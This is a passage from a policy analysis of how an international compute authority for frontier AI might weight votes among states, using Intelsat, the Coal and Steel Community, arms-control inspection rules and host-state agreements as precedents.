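A winning coalition is thus the United States with five, six, seven or eight other founders. There are 56 + 28 + 8 + 1 = 93 such coalitions, and the United States is decisive in all of them. Any other founder is decisive only when the United States and exactly four of the remaining seven have joined, which can happen in 35 ways. That makes 93 + 8 × 35 = 373 decisive positions, which gives the United States an index of about 25% and each other founder about 9%. On major decisions, a country with 6% of the votes would have more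 power than its share suggests, and the United States would have about half the power its share suggests.

The actual proposal gives the other eight founders much less equity, 15% between them. It reserves another 10% for all countries that agree not to train frontier models, and non-founding members can buy the remaining 23% in stages. The result then depends on which votes are counted in the total. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, another edition of the same text, requires two thirds of the votes on major decisions but omits the condition about founders.

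The table covers the period before anyone but the founders votes, with the 15% split evenly.

| Reading of the rule for major decisions | American share of the base | Partners the United States needs | American index | Index of each other founder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight founders with 6% each (simplified example) | 52% | Any five | 25% | 9% |
| Two thirds of the founders' votes, and six founders | 78% | Any five | 25% | 9% |
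| Two thirds of all equity, including unsold shares, and six founders | 52% | All eight | 11% | 11% |
| Draft treaty: two thirds of the founders' votes | 78% | None | 100% | 0% |

Cutting the eight founders' stake from 48% to 15% does not change their power as long as the voting rule counts founders as well as votes. If it counts only votes, they lose all of their power, including any say over treaty amendments, which the draft classes as major decisions. If the total used to calculate the threshold includes unsold shares, every founder has a veto, because all nine together hold 67%, barely more than the two thirds required.

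Companies could buy shares but not vote, so their purchases would shrink the pool of voting equity. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and would meet the two-thirds requirement alone without buying another share.

The reserved 10% of equity does little to balance this. Half of it would be divided equally among countries and half by population. India, with about 18% of the world's people, would receive roughly 0.9% of the equity if every country took part. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the governing board, so India would still have to invest money to get a seat.

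The major decisions include enforcement, the choice of company and the principles that the AI must follow, but not changes to the training threshold, which starts at 10²⁷ FLOP, or approval for a member to train above it. Both are apparently ordinary decisions, so the United States could raise the threshold, or let one of its own companies exceed it, over the objections of every other member.

Forethought argues that giving other countries influence over a small number of decisions secures most of the benefits of an international project. The United States is more likely to accept such a project, and day-to-day decisions stay quick. This arrangement is plausible for a project that will spend vast sums and pay dividends, because investors expect control in proportion to what they risk. Forethought describes the plan as work in progress and has grown more hesitant about whether an international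 project is desirable.

Money is a worse basis for a body that only licenses or restricts compute. Such a body would pay no dividends, and influence over it might be very cheap. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts American technology companies' spending on compute clusters at some $670 billion this year. If a regulator cost $500 million a year to run, its entire budget would be less than a thousandth of that. A government that could buy votes by contributing more could therefore gain a majority cheaply, especially if its companies helped to pay. A treaty that weighted votes by money would need to fix each state's contribution, as the United Nations does for its regular budget, instead of accepting whatever a state offers.

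### The satellite organisation behind the plan

Forethought took its voting rule from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up Intelsat in 1964 under interim agreements. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic.

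This measure favoured the United States, which made more international calls than any other country. The estimate also counted domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, so calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico added to the American total. Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1%. New members could receive at most 17% of the votes, taken proportionally from the founders, which Forethought says kept the American share above 50.5%. But that reduction would have taken 60.1% down to 49.9%, so the starting share was probably 61%.

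The United States still could not make fourteen types of important decision alone. These decisions needed U.S. votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5%, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed within sixty days. The votes of those three countries were then enough, so Europe could delay a launch but not stop it permanently.

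A compute authority could also use a falling threshold. A board might need broad support to approve a training run in the first two months and less afterwards. But a falling threshold helps whoever wants to act, which is much safer for launching a satellite than for training a dangerous model. The lower threshold would be more useful for tightening limits than for loosening them.

In practice, members took most decisions unanimously, so the formal shares may have mattered mainly as a threat. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40%, regardless of how much the United States used the satellites, and created an assembly in which each country had one vote.

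The European governments accepted American control in the 1960s because they expected to bargain from a stronger position later, and the United States had promised to renegotiate. Forethought's draft includes a similar promise, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI's development or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. That timing is risky for the partners of the United States, because they would have less leverage than when they signed if AGI gave it a decisive economic or military lead. Forethought notes that a country whose dominance is growing has less reason to trade away later influence.

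However, the allies now have leverage that the Europeans lacked in 1964. The United States didn't need foreign technology to build satellites, but it still needs Taiwan and the Netherlands to make leading AI chips.

### Counting chips

The United States has such a large share of the world's compute that weighting votes by compute would hardly produce an international body. Compute still seems a natural basis for votes in a compute authority, because the states with the most chips would give up the most under a restriction, and the restriction would fail without them.

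The newest national figures come from customs records and data on domestic chip production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries.

| Share needed to pass | United States alone (72%) | All other states together (28%) |
|---|---|---|
| One half | Passes any motion | Cannot pass or block anything |
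| Two thirds | Passes any motion | Cannot pass or block anything |
| Three quarters | Falls 3 points short | Can block if they stay almost completely united |

The index suggests that the three-quarters rule does little to constrain the United States. The summary figures do not divide the 18% among countries, so this example assumes nine states with 2% each. The United States then needs the support of either China or any two of the nine. It is decisive in all 1,014 winning coalitions, while China is decisive in 10 and each smaller state in 8. This gives the United States an index of about 93%, China 0.9% and each smaller state 0.7%. China has five times as many votes as a smaller state but only a quarter more power. It would gain a veto only if the required share rose above 90%.

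Neither default would change the outcome much under a one-half or two-thirds rule. If the treaty bans large training runs unless the authority approves them, the United States can approve its own. If the treaty allows runs unless the authority forbids them, nobody else can forbid an American run. In both cases the United States would also control what other countries may train.

Even the three-quarters rule might not constrain the United States for long. The American share of compute acquired in the first half of 2026 was 78%, according to a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). If that continued, the overall American share would reach 75% once the world's stock had doubled. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new computing capacity is doubling every nine months, so this could happen within a year. A treaty negotiated around today's shares might be out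 of date before enough states had ratified it.

Growth elsewhere could also reduce the American share. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that by 2031 the United States will have just under 70% of the world's compute, China about 15% and Europe about 5%. The United States would still meet a two-thirds threshold alone, but it would fall about one percentage point short of three quarters even with Europe's support.

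The choice of measure would be as contentious as the use of telephone traffic was in 1964. China's share ranges from about 5% to 18%, depending on what the count includes.

| What the formula counts | China's share |
|---|---|
| Computing power of chips acquired since 2022 | About 10% |
| Number of AI chips | About 18% |
| Computing power owned by Chinese companies, end of 2025 | Just over 5% |
| Electrical power of AI chips | About 11% |
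| Performance of GPU clusters in the country, May 2025 | 15% |

China gets a larger share of votes when the formula counts chips rather than computing power, because many of its chips are less powerful. The ownership figure, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, leaves out chips smuggled past American export controls. The cluster figure, also from Epoch AI, is the oldest and uses a different method, so the difference between 15% and 10% does not show that China's share has fallen by a third.

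Which government gets the votes for compute also depends on whether chips are counted by location or by owner. Most American compute belongs to private companies, some of which also build data centres abroad. Counting by location gives the votes for those data centres to the host government, while counting by owner gives the host none, even though the chips use its land and electricity.

If votes were weighted by compute, several countries that matter to the AI industry would have almost no say. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that South Korea, Italy and Australia have no publicly known major concentrations of AI chips in operation. South Korea would therefore have almost no votes, even though its companies make memory for AI chips. The major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe appear to have less computing power combined than a single site in Indiana built for Amazon and Anthropic.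 Under Forethought's rule for major decisions, by contrast, Australia and South Korea would each count as a founder, with the same 9% index as Germany.

### Paying states to build

The most serious objection to weighting votes by compute is that it rewards states for acquiring more of what the authority is supposed to restrain. If a country with 2 of the world's 100 units of compute doubles its stock and nobody else builds, its share of the votes rises from 2% to 3.9%. Its rivals then have a reason to build too. If every country doubles its stock, the shares return to where they started, but the authority has twice as much compute to license and inspect.

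Chips already bring wealth and military advantages, so the extra votes might not change many decisions about building more compute. But they could matter near a voting threshold. A group of states with 32% of the compute could gain the power to block two-thirds decisions by adding a few large clusters, and the group about to lose control would want to build more in response.

Weighting votes by compute would also reward governments that can build data centres quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that the time needed to connect a data centre to power matters more to its economics than electricity prices or tax breaks. The United States and the United Arab Emirates rank highest in their model, and Germany ranks last. A country with strict planning rules would tend to lose votes for reasons unrelated to its judgement about AI safety.

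One benefit of weighting votes by compute is that governments would have a reason to declare their chips, if only declared and inspected chips counted. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025, about a third of the country's compute. China might register some of these chips to gain votes. But the authority's inspectors would then decide how many votes each state has, so a dispute over a chip count would also be a dispute over control of the board.

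Treaty drafters could weaken the incentive to build more compute by fixing vote shares as of a past date, so that new chips bring no votes. The shares would then become outdated, and updating them would take an unpopular amendment. A future date would be worse, since it would encourage everyone to build before it arrived. Drafters could also cap any one state's share, as Intelsat did. A state whose compute already put it above the cap would gain no votes by building more, though the others still would. If the United States were capped at 40% and the rest were divided in proportion to compute, China would have about 21% and the others 39%. The United States could then lose an ordinary vote but could still block anything that needed two thirds.

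A more unusual option gives states votes for compute they have shut down or placed under joint control. This rewards restraint, and a state with no compute to give up gets no votes. But the largest holder could still gain the most votes, and it would give up its least useful chips first.

### What coal and steel producers agreed in 1951

The European Coal and Steel Community had to divide power among countries whose coal and steel industries differed greatly in size. A 2026 proposal for an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources uses the Community as a model because it quickly brought together the heavy industries of countries that had recently been at war. The proposed organisation would gather most frontier compute into a few secure sites, supervise the development of safe AI there and coordinate pauses if safe development proved impossible.

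The 1951 treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community set up a High Authority of nine people who decided by majority and could not take instructions from governments. A Council of ministers had to approve some of the Authority's decisions, and a parliamentary assembly could dismiss the Authority. The proposed compute organisation would start with a similarly strong executive and similar checks. The proposal gives less detail on how member states would vote, so the Community's voting rule is worth examining.

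Article 28 of that treaty gave each of the six members one vote, regardless of production, when the High Authority needed the Council's assent. At least four ministers had to agree, including one from a country that produced 20% or more of the Community's coal and steel by value. Only France and West Germany produced that much. A proposal also passed on a three-to-three vote if France and West Germany both supported it and the High Authority stood by it after a second reading.

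Under this rule, the two big producers, France and West Germany, each had a Banzhaf index of about 26%. Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had about 12% each, even though Luxembourg was far smaller than the others. France and West Germany could block any motion together, but neither had a veto alone, because the other could pass a motion with three of the smaller states.

The rule is attractive for a compute authority because extra production brought no extra votes once a country had passed 20%, so only a country close to that line had an incentive to build more. But the rule depended on having two large producers with different interests. If a compute authority copied the 20% test today, only the United States would meet it. China would fall short even on a count of chips, at about 18%. Every majority would have to include the United States, giving it a veto that no country had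 in 1951. Lowering the line to 10% might restore the balance, though on Epoch's figure of "about 10%", whether China qualified would depend on rounding.

The Community also shows how producers can resist limits on production. In 1959, when Europe had too much coal, the High Authority asked the Council to declare a crisis so that the Authority could impose production quotas, but the Council refused. A compute authority that needed its members' approval to cap chip production could face the same problem.

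As a safeguard, the compute organisation would let a minority of its members impose a pause even if the executive opposed it. Members could also collectively switch off compute if enough of them agreed, and the proposal gives around 30% of members as an illustrative threshold. If the threshold were a share of compute instead, the United States could impose a pause alone, while all other countries together, with 28% of compute, could not.

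The organisation would also allocate computing power through quotas that gradually give more weight to population and need. If votes were weighted by compute, they would slowly come to reflect population as well.

### Counting people

The argument for weighting votes by population is that advanced AI could affect everyone, including people whose governments own no chips. Population weighting also avoids rewarding countries for building more compute. Population changes slowly, governments won't try to raise birth rates to gain votes, and most already count their populations.

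In 2024, Rufo Guerreschi's Harnessing AI Risk Initiative proposed weighting votes by both population and economic output in an assembly that would draft a treaty on AI. The treaty would create one organisation to ban dangerous AI, set safety standards and run a joint laboratory with a budget of more than $15 billion. The plan is modelled on the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, which approved its text by majority and required nine of the thirteen states to ratify it.

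The assembly would weight votes mainly by population and gross domestic product (GDP). Guerreschi includes GDP because countries differ greatly in power and AI capability, and because more than three billion people cannot read or have no internet access. The organisation would have to bring literacy and internet access to nearly everyone in its member states by a set date. As it did so, the influence of GDP would fall to zero.

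The plan does not specify each element's initial weight. If the elements were weighted equally at the start, the United States would begin with roughly 15% of the votes and end with 4%, while India would rise from about 11% to 18%. These figures use GDP at market exchange rates. Adjusting for price differences would cut the American share of GDP from about 26% to 15%, which could reduce the United States' initial votes by a third.

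The table compares the main formulas, assuming that every country joins. Figures for population and GDP are rounded.

| Basis | United States | China | Everyone else | Can the United States alone block a two-thirds vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per UN member | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% | No |
| Population | 4% | 17% | 79% | No |
| GDP at market exchange rates | 26% | 17% | 57% | No |
| Half population, half GDP | 15% | 17% | 68% | No |
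| Compute since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 18% | Yes |
| Compute, with a 40% cap | 40% | 21% | 39% | Yes |

Early members would receive temporary voting advantages, so votes would not depend on the formula alone. If only one of the United States and China joined, its participation would be suspended until the other did. This would protect each from being bound by rules that did not apply to the other, but the assembly could do most of its drafting without the two countries that hold over 80% of the world's compute.

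Citizens would directly elect 20% of the delegates, and a random draw would select another 5%. Unlike members of a board of states, these delegates would not have to vote as their government wants. The Banzhaf calculations above assume that each country casts all its votes together. If a large country's delegates split, its government has less power than its share of votes implies. The other 75% of delegates could still reach a two-thirds majority if they agreed, so the elected and randomly chosen delegates would matter mainly when governments were divided.

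If votes were weighted by population, China and India, which have about 35% of the world's people, could together block any two-thirds decision. In 1946 the British scientist Lionel Penrose worked out that weighting votes in proportion to population gives the citizens of large countries too much influence if each country casts its votes as a block. One person's chance of deciding a national election falls roughly with the square root of the population, so he argued that a country's voting power should rise with the square root. India has about 270 times as many people as New Zealand, but by Penrose's rule it should have only about 16 times as much power. His argument assumes that delegates vote as their citizens wish, so it has little force for a government that does not hold free elections.

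Developing countries have generally preferred equal votes to weighted ones. *Lit review of some international organisations* notes that they opposed weighted voting in the 1960s and 1970s. The United States kept the Intelsat negotiations away from the United Nations partly because it expected developing countries to insist on one vote per country. Equal votes would suit many developing countries better than votes by population, which would mostly strengthen Asia's most populous states. The IAEA Board gives each member one vote and still takes decisions, but it does not license reactors.

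In a population-weighted authority, countries that would bear none of the immediate cost could supply the votes to order American and Chinese companies to stop training. If the training is dangerous, those countries have as much reason to vote as anyone. They might also vote for a halt because they want a share of the technology and have no other way to bargain for it.

A treaty could require decisions to pass two tests, as Forethought does with votes and founders. Suppose a decision to raise the training threshold needed the support of countries with two thirds of the world's compute and half of its population. The United States would pass the compute test alone but would need the support of countries with another 46% of the world's people. Those countries could not raise the threshold without the United States. Under this rule, the United States would gain no power by adding chips, but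 other states would gain from building until they jointly held more than a third of the compute and could block a decision themselves.

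## How many votes should it take to start or stop an inspection?

However a compute authority distributes its votes, it needs a rule for cases in which a few members suspect a secret data centre and many others would rather not take sides. Two arms-control treaties have opposite rules for this. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless a very large majority votes to stop it, while under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, an inspection begins only if a majority approves it.

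### Two opposite defaults

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of any place on another member's territory. The accuser sends its request to the governing board and the director-general at the same time. The director-general checks that the request is complete, begins preparations and notifies the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive.

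The board can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request. To do so, three quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, must vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision, so if both sit on the board, the 31 votes must come from the other 39 members. The inspection then goes ahead if at least nine of those 39 support it or abstain.

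Under the test-ban treaty, a board of 51 states must decide within 96 hours of a request whether to approve an inspection, which needs at least 30 votes in favour (CTBTO, 2022). The accuser and the accused may join the debate but not vote. If both have seats, 20 of the other 49 members can prevent the inspection by opposing it or abstaining.

Thirty votes is between a simple majority of all members (26) and the two thirds (34) that the treaty requires for most other matters of substance. The United States and China agreed on this number late in the negotiations, because China wanted more than a simple majority.

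Suppose a board of 51 states must decide whether to inspect a suspected data centre, and neither the accuser nor the accused has a seat. Twenty members favour the inspection, 12 oppose it and 19 abstain.

| Rule | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 39 to stop | Inspection goes ahead |
| Test-ban treaty | 30 to start | No inspection |
| Majority of votes cast, the IAEA Board's usual rule | 17 of 32 to start | Inspection goes ahead |
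| Majority of all members | 26 to start | No inspection |
| Consensus | No objection | No inspection |

Under the chemical weapons rule, the 12 opponents would need all 19 abstainers and eight of the supporters to vote with them to stop the inspection. If the board had 41 members, as the convention's actual board does, only nine would abstain, and the inspection would still go ahead. Under the test-ban rule, the 20 supporters would need the votes of ten abstainers to start an inspection. An abstention therefore helps the inspectors under the chemical weapons rule and the accused state under the test-ban rule.

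The treaties deal with different kinds of evidence, which may partly explain the difference. A nuclear explosion leaves seismic records and radioactive traces, and a request under the test-ban treaty must be based on data from the treaty's monitoring network or a state's own technical means. Evidence at a chemical plant can be removed much faster. An illegal AI training run is probably closer to the chemical case, since its operators could delete the logs and the model within hours, though they would struggle to move thousands of chips in that time.

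### Different votes at different stages

The test-ban treaty reverses its default once the inspectors are at work.

| Decision | Votes needed, out of 51 | If the vote falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Begin the inspection | 30 in favour | No inspection |
| Stop it after the progress report, due within 25 days | 26 in favour | It continues |
| Drill for samples | 26 in favour | No drilling |
| Extend it by up to 70 days beyond the normal 60 | 26 in favour | It ends on schedule |
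| Overrule the inspectors' advice to end early | 34 in favour | It ends |

If 30 members approve an inspection and ten of them later lose interest, the remaining 20 are too few to authorise drilling or an extension. But the inspectors can still finish their 60 days unless 26 members vote to end the inspection. The accused state therefore gains little by wearing down a few supporters after the inspection has begun.

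A compute authority could also set different rules for entering a site and for the most intrusive work there. Counting chips and measuring electricity use reveal fairly little about a company's methods, so inspectors might start these under the chemical weapons rule, which makes inspections easy to begin. They might then need a majority vote of the board to examine training code or a model's parameters, the numbers that a system learns in training. But the code may be the only proof of a violation, and waiting for a vote gives the operator time to replace it.

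### How often states have used them

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though governments have repeatedly accused one another of breaking it. A low voting barrier is evidently not enough to get states to request inspections. An accuser may have to reveal some of its intelligence, can expect the accused to retaliate, and will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing.

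The test-ban rule has no track record because the treaty isn't in force. The entry-into-force clause, reproduced by CTBTO, requires ratification by all 44 states on a list of countries that had nuclear reactors in the 1990s. The United States and China are on the list and have not ratified. Inspectors have held field exercises, but no board has ever had to gather the 30 votes the rule requires.

The IAEA's equivalent is the special inspection, which the agency can request when a state's declarations and routine inspections do not give it enough information to do its job. It has rarely used this power. It carried out a special inspection in Romania in 1992, at the government's request, and demanded one from North Korea in 1993.

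### North Korea refuses

Unlike the two treaties, the IAEA lets the head of its secretariat, the director-general, request a special inspection without a vote. If the state resists, the Board can declare access "essential and urgent" and call on the state to grant it.

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. According to a briefing to the Security Council published by the IAEA (1993), the country declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. The agency's samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times. The director-general, Hans Blix, said the plutonium and nuclear waste that North Korea had declared were like two gloves that did not match.

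Two IAEA officials visited a suspicious building at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre in September 1992. Their hosts told them it had one storey, and they saw only military equipment. Satellite images taken during construction later revealed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. At another site, workers were covering what looked like a waste store with earth and planting trees on it. The United States had supplied the images, according to a history held by the United Nations.

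The agency concentrated on waste because it is hard to hide. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. Similarly, a finished AI model fits on a few storage drives, but the cluster that trained it fills a building.

The agency's staff first tried to arrange an informal visit, which they thought North Korea would accept more readily than a special inspection. After months of talks, Blix made the formal request on 9 February 1993. North Korea replied that the two sites were military and had nothing to do with nuclear work. The Board studied the pictures in a closed session and backed the request on 25 February without a vote. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April, 51 days after the formal request,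 and reported it to the Security Council.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect, according to WISE. It still did not let the inspectors in. In a September letter quoted in a United Nations document, its atomic energy minister told the agency that it "must not unilaterally insist on our acceptance of inspection only" and described the dispute as a political issue created by the United States.

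A lower voting threshold would have made no difference, because the Board supported the inspectors whenever Blix asked it to. North Korea controlled the sites and was willing to accept the consequences of refusing. The IAEA has the same difficulty in Iran today, although Al-Monitor reports that its current head, Rafael Grossi, has called access "Iran's legal obligation".

The case also weakens the assumption that a secretariat will act quickly if nobody has to vote. Blix's staff waited almost five months between the September visit and the formal request, largely because they wanted to avoid a confrontation.

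### Can the United States or China block an inspection of itself?

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, any member can request a challenge inspection if it has credible information about dangerous AI activities, and the Council can also propose one. Article X then requires the Council to approve the inspection by consensus, as Article III does for all proactive decisions. Neither article excludes a suspected state from the decision, so either of the Council's two members can block an inspection of its own territory or an ally's.

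The draft models this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention and quotes its right to request an inspection of any site, but reverses its voting rule. Under the convention, three quarters of the board must vote to stop an inspection, whereas under the draft a single refusal is enough, even from the accused.

If both countries approve, the host state must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from a member state may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. This would make it hard to remove chips but would not stop anyone inside from deleting files.

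The accuser and the accused must also both accept the inspectors. The Coalition Technical Body helps maintain lists of approved inspectors, which should prevent most last-minute disputes. But a state could reject every candidate as a second way to block the visit, and third countries could do the same.

The draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country. The limit hardly matters to the United States or China, which can refuse them all. It matters more to the other members, which have no vote on the Council and might otherwise face constant inspections.

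The earlier draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allowed a majority of the fifteen-seat board to approve a challenge inspection, so neither country could have blocked an inspection alone.

### What intelligence and resident inspectors can replace

Much of the checking in the November draft needs no Council vote. Some inspectors would approve training runs, and others would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities. The draft also suggests two optional measures, which are placing auditors from the two countries in high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories, and letting the two countries interview researchers. A researcher's own government may oversee the interview.

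At declared sites, these resident inspectors make up for most of the access that can be lost to a veto. If China suspects that a monitored American data centre is breaking the rules, it does not need a challenge inspection, because inspectors are already inside. Undeclared sites have no resident inspectors, so each country depends mainly on its own intelligence about them.

To help these efforts, the draft has members promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other means of surveillance, and not to deliberately conceal activities from them. Members must also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

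Scher and colleagues acknowledge that intelligence services may be unable to see what happens inside a rival's military facilities. A thermal image might show that a building uses as much electricity as a large AI cluster, but not whether the chips are training a prohibited model or running a permitted one. Intelligence would therefore often give reason to suspect a violation without establishing whether one had occurred.

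Suppose China suspects that there is a compute cluster on an American military base, and the United States refuses an inspection because the base houses an unrelated weapons programme. China can drop the matter or act on its suspicion. It might even treat the refusal as part of the credible evidence needed for Protective Actions such as military strikes. Allowing the inspection could be much less dangerous, even if it exposed a few military secrets.

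Reciprocity might limit such refusals, since a country that blocks one inspection can expect its rival to block the next. But this only works while both countries want to inspect each other about equally often. Other members have less protection. They may use their own intelligence services, but they are not entitled to all the information that the Coalition Technical Body gives the two leading powers, and they cannot approve an inspection of either one.

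If a Council of two excluded the accused from the decision, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, the accuser would be the only voter. Each country could then order inspections of the other whenever it liked, up to the annual limit, which would allow one about every 18 days. That seems a reasonable trade-off if the two countries mainly fear secret projects, but a government with many military secrets would probably want a lower limit.

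### Leaving the decision to the secretariat

A secretariat could order an inspection as soon as its analysts saw a reason for one. Under the test-ban treaty, the board may take four days to decide, and inspectors may arrive as late as six days after the request. Those four days also give the accused state time to lobby hesitant governments by offering them aid or threatening to oppose them on another matter. It would need only enough abstentions to keep the votes in favor below 30.

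If the staff decide whether to inspect, governments have no votes to trade. No government has to accuse another in public either, so a secretariat might be more willing to act than the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been.

The power is easy to abuse, though. An agency without its own satellites depends on what its members choose to show it, so a government with good intelligence could direct inspectors towards its rivals. North Korea's complaint about American influence was self-serving, but the decisive images did come from the United States. A secretariat could reduce this risk by checking members' evidence against its own measurements, as the IAEA did with its plutonium and waste samples.

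Both treaties have some protection against abusive requests by states. Under the test-ban treaty, the board can make the accuser pay for preparations, or suspend its right to request inspections or to sit on the board. The chemical weapons board can consider charging the accuser for the inspection. These penalties would not work on a director-general. The board could dismiss one who harassed a member, but only after the inspectors had been inside.

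The need to protect secrets is another reason to keep governments involved. The test-ban treaty requires inspectors to start with the least intrusive methods where possible. It also gives the inspected state 48 hours to comment on the draft report and identify unrelated information that should stay inside the secretariat. Both treaties let a state protect sensitive information unrelated to the suspected violation. Separating such information from evidence is much harder in an AI laboratory, because the training code that would prove a violation may also be the company's most valuable secret.

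The hardest objection to answer concerns consent. A government might defy an official's order more readily than a decision by dozens of states, and it can always threaten to leave the treaty. But North Korea defied the whole Board and announced its withdrawal, so a vote offers only limited protection against either.

A compute authority could let its secretariat order the first visit on written technical grounds. The board would then have 12 hours to stop the visit by a vote of three quarters of all its members, with the accused state excluded from voting. The secretariat would have to identify any evidence that came from a member government, at least to the board. Anything that exposed code or model parameters would need a further vote. On a large board, the three-quarters threshold would prevent the accused state and a few allies from blocking the visit, but would let members stop an inspection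 that a large majority of them considered abusive.

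## Where would the hardware stand, and what could the host state do?

Whatever the board had voted, the government of the country where a site stands could refuse visas to inspectors the board had approved, cut off a joint laboratory's electricity, or send soldiers into the building. Organisations try to prevent this with a host-state agreement, a treaty with the country that hosts their offices or facilities.

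### What a host promises

The IAEA's 1957 headquarters agreement with Austria is fairly typical. The premises are inviolable, so Austrian officials may enter on official business only with the director-general's consent. Austria may not search or confiscate the agency's property, and its courts cannot try staff for what they do in their official capacity. Austria must admit staff and national delegates of any nationality and protect the building from intruders. If electricity or water runs short, it must treat the agency's needs as equal to those of its own essential departments. The agency must not let the building become a refuge for people avoiding arrest.

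Three arbitrators settle disputes between Austria and the agency. Each side picks one, and those two choose the third. The arbitrators have no police to enforce their decisions, so the agreement ultimately depends on Austria wanting the agency to stay.

An organisation that mainly holds meetings has some leverage over its host state because it can threaten to leave. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, who was due to address the UN General Assembly in New York. The Assembly voted 154 to 2 to hold the debate in Geneva instead, and met there within two weeks. Offices are harder to move. When Arab governments wanted to move a World Health Organization office out of Egypt, the International Court of Justice advised in 1980 that the organisation and Egypt had to consult each other and allow reasonable notice. A data centre with 100,000 chips would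 be even harder to move, so a compute authority could not credibly threaten to leave at short notice.

A headquarters agreement does not give inspectors the right to enter other countries. Many states have accepted a separate agreement, the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which requires them to issue an inspector's visa within a month of the request and make it valid for at least a year. Governments can still reject individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced ones.

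Estonia has a host-state agreement with Luxembourg for computers. Under the 2017 treaty, Estonia keeps copies of important state records in a "data embassy" there, which Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) launches a framework for digital embassies, intended to build trust in shared AI infrastructure. If Luxembourg seized the servers, Estonia would still have the original records, but a compute authority whose host seized its hardware would lose its chips.

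### Uranium in Kazakhstan and a tunnel under France

The IAEA also owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, for countries that lose their normal supply of reactor fuel. Its Board voted to create this fuel bank in 2010, by 28 to none with six abstentions. The bank is inside a metallurgical plant in the city of Oskemen and holds up to 90 tonnes, enough to power a large city for about three years. Kazakhstan guards the uranium, applies its own safety and security laws, and pays storage costs such as electricity and staff.

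A country can buy from the bank if it cannot get fuel on the market or from another government, has a safeguards agreement covering all its peaceful nuclear activities, and has no safeguards problem pending before the Board. The director-general can then approve the sale without a new vote, and the buyer pays in advance. Kazakhstan has no say over who gets the fuel. But Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the agency also needed transit agreements with Russia and China. A data centre that depended on a neighbouring country's power lines or cables would have a similar problem.

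CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, has two host countries. It began on Swiss land near Geneva and needed an agreement with France in 1965 to expand across the border. Its largest accelerator is in a 27-kilometre ring tunnel, mostly under France. Each country could stop the machine but could not run it with only its own part of the tunnel. Building a compute cluster across a border would give less protection, because each host could still run its part as a smaller cluster.

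CERN gets most of its electricity from the French grid. During the energy shortage of 2022, it shut down its accelerators two weeks early for the winter and planned to run them 20% less the following year. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, and the host states, France and Switzerland, get no extra votes in return for the land and power. They supervise radiation safety at the site through a separate agreement with the laboratory.

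These hosts have little reason to seize the reactor fuel they hold. Kazakhstan already mines more uranium than any other country, and nobody can make a bomb from the fuel without enriching it further. A host government would have far more reason to seize a large stock of AI chips, since it could use them at once.

### The balance of 1946

The consultants who designed the Atomic Development Authority expected that a United Nations guard could be little more than a symbol against the host country's army. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore proposed that the Authority's charter set principles for siting plants and stockpiles to maintain a "strategic balance" among nations. A country that seized the plants on its territory would then face rivals with similar plants on theirs. Seizure would also be, in the report's words, "a clear signal of warlike intent".

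*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* raises two problems with distributing nuclear stockpiles and mining among nations. One is how to keep stockpiles from becoming unduly large in one nation and small in another. The other is which mines to operate when the world does not need the output of all of them. Chips are easier to distribute than uranium deposits, but they need buildings and a lot of electricity.

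The balance would also have taken years to achieve. In 1946 the big plants were all American, and the United States would have lost most of its advantage only once the plan was in full operation. Until then, other countries would have had to trust the United States.

A compute authority would start in much the same position. If four host countries each held a quarter of the existing chips, the United States, which has about 72%, would have to ship almost two thirds of its chips abroad. If all new chips went to the other three hosts instead, and the world's stock kept doubling every nine months, the American share would fall to a quarter in about 14 months. A treaty that capped chip production would slow this.

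### Monitored chips on national soil

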